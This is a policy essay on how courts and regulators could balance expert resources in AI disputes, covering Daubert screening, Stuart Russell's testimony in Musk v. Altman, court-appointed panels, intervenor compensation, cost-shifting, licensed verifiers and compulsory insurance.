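US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told them to examine the expert's methods. They can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has gone through peer review, how often it errs and whether other specialists accept it. *Medical Causation and Expert Testimony* notes that an expert can fail to meet one of these criteria and still testify.

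The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* gives the current text, which requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets several requirements, including that it rest on "sufficient facts or data". A reviewer who has run a model 3,000 times can meet that last requirement more easily than one who never got access to the model. A developer that withholds evidence can therefore attack the claimant's expert for not having seen it.

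Screening also hurts claimants more than developers because claimants usually have the burden of proof. A family that loses its only expert on causation will probably lose the case before trial, while a developer can win without calling any witnesses.

Cooper (2015), in *Judicial Treatment of Daubert Motions*, examined 2,127 rulings in federal civil cases. Defendants had filed 71 percent of the motions and succeeded at least in part 50 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for plaintiffs. Judges therefore restricted plaintiffs' experts about three times as often as defendants' experts. Plaintiffs may call more experts, so the ratio doesn't prove that judges treat them unfairly.

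Other studies also found that plaintiffs' experts face more challenges than defendants' experts. *Expert Economist Testimonies Are Challenged More Often in Antitrust Cases* (Peruzzi, 2025) found this among economists. Sundararaman and Tyler found it among damages experts in nearly 1,300 decisions in intellectual property cases, but judges excluded the two sides' experts at similar rates.

A challenge raises the cost of using an expert even when it fails. The lawyers have to write a defense, and its quality matters because only 16 percent of motions in Cooper's sample led to a hearing. Judges then took an average of 84 days to rule. A party that questions the other side's expert before trial normally also has to pay for that expert's time.

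It is less clear that screening changes who wins. Cooper found that the outcome of defendants' motions had little effect on later success, though plaintiffs with weakened cases may have settled for less, and those settlements wouldn't count as losses. Helland and Klick, in *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, found very little evidence that adopting the *Daubert* standard changed the kinds of experts parties hired in state courts.

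Cooper suggests that judges could save time and money by dealing with experts early. In an AI case, an early deadline could hurt the claimant if it came before the developer handed over its logs.

### An AI safety expert in *Musk v. Altman*

Both sides in *Musk v. Altman* could afford any expert they wanted, so the case shows how a judge screens AI safety testimony when money isn't an obstacle. Elon Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by pursuing profit, and his lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly 50 years.

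Russell offered four opinions: AI is a powerful technology, it carries substantial risks without more work on controlling it, companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI anyway, and the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them adequately. OpenAI argued at a March 2026 hearing that these were just Russell's personal views, Local News Matters reports.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers admitted Russell's first three opinions. OpenAI had said that the third rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article, but she thought his experience and his evidence of huge private investment were enough.

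The judge excluded the fourth opinion. OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell put the risk to humankind at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, which would add up to roughly 10 to 26 percent. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had only cited other people's estimates, without adopting them. She ruled that an expert can't simply pass on such claims, and that unsupported probabilities could unfairly prejudice the jury.

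Musk's lawyer later argued that the judge had banned only the numbers. On 30 April she barred any mention of catastrophe or extinction and said the trial was not about the safety of AI, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Russell testified on 4 May. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) reports that he charged $5,000 an hour and listed dangers such as discrimination, job losses and psychosis among chatbot users. He had offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* points out that his testimony couldn't by itself show that the company had broken a specific commitment.

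The jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors never reached the merits, so the verdict doesn't show whether Russell persuaded anyone.

A witness could tell the New York City Council that the chance of an AI takeover was one in three, but this jury couldn't hear similar testimony. Excluding a number that has no method behind it seems right, but the same rule will make it hard to present evidence about any catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, because nobody can report an error rate for it. Expert evidence about a particular model's measured failures should be much more likely to be admitted.

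Few claimants could afford Russell. Forty hours of his time would cost $200,000. In the earlier contest model, the claimant with a $1 million claim would spend only slightly more than that on the whole lawsuit.

The judge did limit one advantage of money. She gave each party a fixed number of hours at trial, and court staff tracked how much each used, Local News Matters reports. When Musk complained that three of OpenAI's experts would repeat one another, she let OpenAI call them because their testimony would use up its own time. Time limits stop a rich party from dragging out a trial, but they don't limit the months of preparation beforehand.

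### Experts who work for the judge

Hired experts have a reason to favor whoever pays them. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, an expert for the manufacturer 3M typed "Show how 3M is 0% at fault" into ChatGPT while preparing his testimony, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint her own expert. She can choose anyone who agrees to serve, and both sides can question the expert before and during the trial. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares the judge decides. She could therefore make a developer pay most of the cost without letting it choose the expert.

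Judges rarely use this power. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges and reported in 1993 that only about 20 percent had appointed an expert, and about half of those had done so just once. Most judges thought appointed experts could be helpful, but saw their use as a measure for unusual cases and were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence. Judges also had trouble arranging payment when one side was poor, which is when a neutral expert would help most.

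Almost all the judges who had used an appointed expert said the outcome matched the expert's advice. The advice may have been good, but this also means a mistaken expert could effectively decide a case. The weaker party still needs a lawyer or adviser who can spot mistakes, though it may need fewer hours of help than it would to build the technical case itself.

### The breast implant panel

The best-known neutral panel examined whether silicone breast implants cause disease. Thousands of women had sued manufacturers, and the two sides' experts disagreed about the science. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who managed the consolidated federal cases, appointed a toxicologist, an immunologist, an epidemiologist and a rheumatologist. A separate committee had helped him find candidates.

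The scientists reviewed the published research, and the lawyers questioned them on video so that other courts could use the testimony. In late 1998 the scientists reported that the evidence didn't support a link between implants and the immune and connective tissue diseases at issue. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion the following year.

The panel arrived too late to prevent much of the cost. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995, and companies had already agreed to pay many of the claims.

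The plaintiffs also discovered that one panelist, the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell, had financial dealings with Bristol-Myers Squibb, a defendant, while he was serving. They asked Judge Pointer to remove him, but Pointer refused because he found no sign that the dealings had affected Tugwell's work. Careful selection failed to prevent a conflict of interest even in a field with far more independent specialists than AI has.

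Pointer's panelists could read published studies, but a judge who appointed experts in an AI case would also have to order the developer to give them access to its files.

Several experts can correct one another's mistakes if their errors are independent. If each of three such experts is right 90 percent of the time, a majority will be right about 97 percent of the time. But if all three learned their methods at the same developer and share its blind spots, the panel may be no more reliable than one of them.

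### Questioning both experts together

Australian courts and tribunals often keep the parties' own experts but question them together. Lawyers call this "concurrent evidence" or, informally, "hot tubbing". The experts first write separate reports and then meet, usually without lawyers, to list what they agree and disagree about. At the hearing they take the oath together. The judge goes through the list, and the experts can answer and question each other before the lawyers ask questions.

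In a dispute over a chatbot, two experts might discover before the hearing that their results differed because one used a longer system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They could agree to rerun the test, and the judge wouldn't need a day of cross-examination to learn about the prompt.

Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated the method in 2005, and its members generally thought that it made expert evidence clearer and easier to compare. Their opinions don't show that it made their decisions more accurate. A confident expert may also dominate the discussion. The method does little to help a claimant who can't afford an expert, or whose expert saw only a summary of the logs that the developer's expert has read in full.

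### Finding someone neutral

Many specialists who work for developers also own part of them. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that the company was deeply committed to safety. On cross-examination he acknowledged that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million. Nobody presented him as a neutral expert, but a judge looking for specialists would find many with similar financial interests.

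Developers can also use their staff as expert witnesses. In a music copyright case, Anthropic submitted an expert declaration from one of its data scientists. Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony* reports that the judge struck part of it because a citation contained a false title and authors, apparently invented by an AI model. Anyone could have found that mistake with a web search, but an opponent would have much more trouble finding an error in an analysis of data that only the company holds.

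Nonprofits have conflicts of interest too. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that its funders include current and former employees of leading AI companies, though not their executives. Brundage said that these donors know the companies' problems and want more accountability. That is plausible, but a lawyer could reasonably ask whether the donors also hold shares in those companies.

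If judges excluded everyone with a past connection to a developer, they might have nobody left who understands the systems. A better rule would require experts to disclose their shares, job offers, research grants and free computing credits, and would bar those who could gain from the outcome. A former employee who has sold her shares might then be acceptable.

Judges can also split a question into parts so that they need fewer AI specialists. A psychiatrist can assess whether a chatbot's replies were dangerous for a suicidal user, and a statistician can say whether a sample of conversations was large enough. Pointer chose his panel in much the same way, by looking for experts in the relevant scientific disciplines.

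### Paying the weaker side

California has paid public-interest groups to take part in utility cases since the 1980s. A group that wants to contest an electricity price increase tells the state's Public Utilities Commission early in the case that it intends to ask for compensation. It has to show that paying for its own participation would cause significant financial hardship. A group of customers can meet this requirement by showing that each member has little at stake compared with the cost of taking part.

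After the decision, the group asks to be reimbursed for its lawyers' and experts' fees at market rates. The commission approves the request only if the group made a "substantial contribution", for example because the commission adopted one of its factual arguments. The utility pays the award and recovers the money through customers' bills, but it can't choose which groups receive awards or stop paying a critic.

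A regulator could use the same arrangement when it reviews a developer's safety case. The developer would reimburse the costs of a group that found a flaw in the tests. This would reward useful work instead of the number of pages submitted, which might limit the information overload that Wagner described.

The main weakness is that the group has to finance its work for months or years without knowing whether the commission will pay. An organization with one employee, such as The Midas Project, might be unable to take that risk, so a regulator would need to pay some of the money in advance. Groups may also avoid arguments that the regulator seems unlikely to accept, even when those arguments are right.

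Such programs also need lasting political support. In 1975 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission pay people who couldn't otherwise afford to take part in its rulemaking. Congress repealed that power in 1994.

Under cost-shifting, by contrast, the losing side pays some or all of the winner's costs. Suppose a claimant has a 70 percent chance of winning $1 million. Her costs are $200,000 and the developer's are $2 million.

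| Rule | If she wins | If she loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | Gains $800,000 | Loses $200,000 | Gains $500,000 |
| The loser pays both sides' costs | Gains $1 million | Loses $2.2 million | Gains $40,000 |
| Only a losing developer pays the other side's costs | Gains $1 million | Loses $200,000 | Gains $640,000 |

The first rule is the usual one in the US. The second, which English courts generally follow, could stop her from suing even though it sounds fair, because she would have a 30 percent chance of losing $2.2 million, which would ruin most people. The developer could also increase her risk by spending more. England has largely followed the third rule for personal injury claims since 2013. US civil rights law has a similar rule on lawyers' fees.

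One-way cost-shifting protects a claimant with a good case, but it can encourage weak claims. It also pays out only at the end, so someone still has to pay the expert in the meantime. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages may pay the expert when the damages could be large, but a nonprofit that only wants a court to order better testing has no damages to share.

### Equality of arms

European human rights law can require a state to help a party that can't afford to defend itself. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing, which includes "equality of arms", meaning that each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other.

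In *Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights applied this principle to a lawsuit by McDonald's against Helen Steel and David Morris, two campaigners with very little money. McDonald's had sued them over a leaflet that accused it of harming workers, animals and the environment, and they had to prove that the accusations were true. The trial took 313 days in court and involved about 130 witnesses and 40,000 pages of documents.

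English law provided no legal aid for defamation cases. The campaigners had occasional help from volunteer lawyers and some latitude from the judge, but they conducted most of the case themselves against an experienced legal team. They lost much of it and had to pay damages.

The European Court of Human Rights held that the UK had denied the campaigners a fair hearing and violated their freedom of expression. It considered what was at stake, how complex the case was and how well the campaigners could represent themselves, but it didn't require the state to make the two sides' resources equal. The court found that, in a case of this size, occasional help from volunteers was no substitute for steady representation by an experienced lawyer.

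A small watchdog sued by a developer in Europe could make a similar argument, and a technical dispute over a model would probably count as complex. But the ruling came almost eight years after the trial ended. It also binds governments rather than companies, so McDonald's didn't have to pay compensation for the unfairness. The US isn't a party to the convention.

A developer can also invoke equality of arms. Companies have a right to a fair hearing under the convention, and European Union law contains a similar guarantee. A provider that had 21 days to answer the European Commission's findings, with much of the file open only to its outside advisers, could argue that it had no reasonable opportunity to reply.

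### Licensed verifiers

Legislators could also reduce the need for expensive disputes by making developers pay for independent checks before anything goes wrong. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the safety results they want and license private organizations to achieve them. Developers would have to buy services from a licensed organization, but could choose among several and switch. Clark works at Anthropic, a developer that would have to buy these services.

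A government could set up an expert group to decide which testing companies can determine whether a model would help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons. Each leading developer would then have to hire one of the approved companies. These companies would compete on price and efficiency. In theory, they couldn't compete by being lenient, because the government would audit their results and could revoke their licenses.

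Several legislatures have considered versions of this idea. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed this year.

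Fathom, the nonprofit behind several of these bills, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework", and compares independent verification to a car crash test.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. The study of brokerage arbitration similarly found that arbitrators who competed for selection became more favorable to the industry. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk and cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX. They reply that a government could watch five or ten verifiers more easily than 1,000 companies, and that rival verifiers would have a reason to expose cheating.

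This reply works better for self-driving cars than for the most advanced models. A government can count crashes and see which verifier's customers have too many, but it can't compare verifiers by how many biological attacks they failed to prevent, because the goal is to have none. Hadfield and Clark also say that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a kind of AI, and the market for leading models may be close to that.

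A government could have developers pay for verification without letting them choose the verifier. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this approach in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants also polluted less.

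This evidence is among the strongest for any approach discussed here because it comes from a randomized experiment. However, the auditors were measuring known pollutants with standard equipment, and claims about a model's hidden behavior are harder to recheck.

How auditors are paid can also affect the quality of their tests. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models auditors who can either invest in good tests or run cheap, useless ones. If a government mainly pays auditors for catching unsafe developers, good auditors may go out of business, because developers who expect a good auditor will behave well, and the auditor will then catch no one and earn little. The paper recommends paying auditors for every audit unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

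Suppose good tests cost an auditor $1 million more than useless ones, and a useless audit has a 25 percent chance of being discovered later. The auditor's fee has to exceed $4 million before the expected loss of that fee outweighs the savings from cheating. If the government checks so rarely that the chance falls to 5 percent, the fee has to exceed $20 million. Paying private auditors therefore doesn't remove the need for a capable public auditor.

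### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the harm, so it has a much stronger reason than a hired verifier to find out how dangerous a model is. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar argument from fire insurance. An insurer that covers a whole street takes into account how a fire-resistant house protects the neighbors, a benefit that the homeowner partly ignores.

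Insurers may not want this role. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

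Compulsory insurance could help with this, because a developer that needs a policy to operate would have to let an insurer inspect its models. But if no insurer offered a policy, the requirement would amount to a ban. An insurer also has little reason to care about losses above its policy limit. With a limit of $1 billion, it would pay only 2 percent of a $50 billion disaster. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957 and combined private insurance with a cap on liability.

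Insurance guarantees that an injured person can collect any damages awarded, but it may make damages harder to win. A liability insurer often pays for its customer's defense and has handled many similar claims, so a claimant could face two repeat players, the developer and its insurer. Putting some of the premiums into a fund for claimants' experts could help offset that advantage.

### Matching the device to the gap

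| Device | Gap it mainly narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert or panel | Expertise | Access to private evidence, and delay |
| Hearing experts together | Time at the hearing | The cost of hiring an expert |
| Fixed trial hours | Time at trial | Unequal preparation |
| Compensation for participants | Money | Costs before the decision |
| One-way cost-shifting | Money | Costs before judgment |
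| Legal aid | Money, from the start | Access to evidence |
| Licensed verifier | Access and expertise, before a dispute | Independence, if the developer chooses |
| Compulsory insurance | Money to pay damages, and the insurer's access | Money to bring a claim, and very large disasters |

In a lawsuit, access to data should usually come first, because the judge may exclude an expert who has none. In the chatbot case, the judge could order the developer to provide the 1,000 flagged conversations, and could appoint a psychiatrist and a statistician to review them. If each worked 100 hours at $500 an hour, they would cost $100,000. The judge could have the developer pay at first and divide the bill after the verdict.

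This approach would work less well for a developer contesting a government order. A company like Anthropic already has money and experts. It needs time to reply and access to the government's reasons, and none of the funding schemes provides either.
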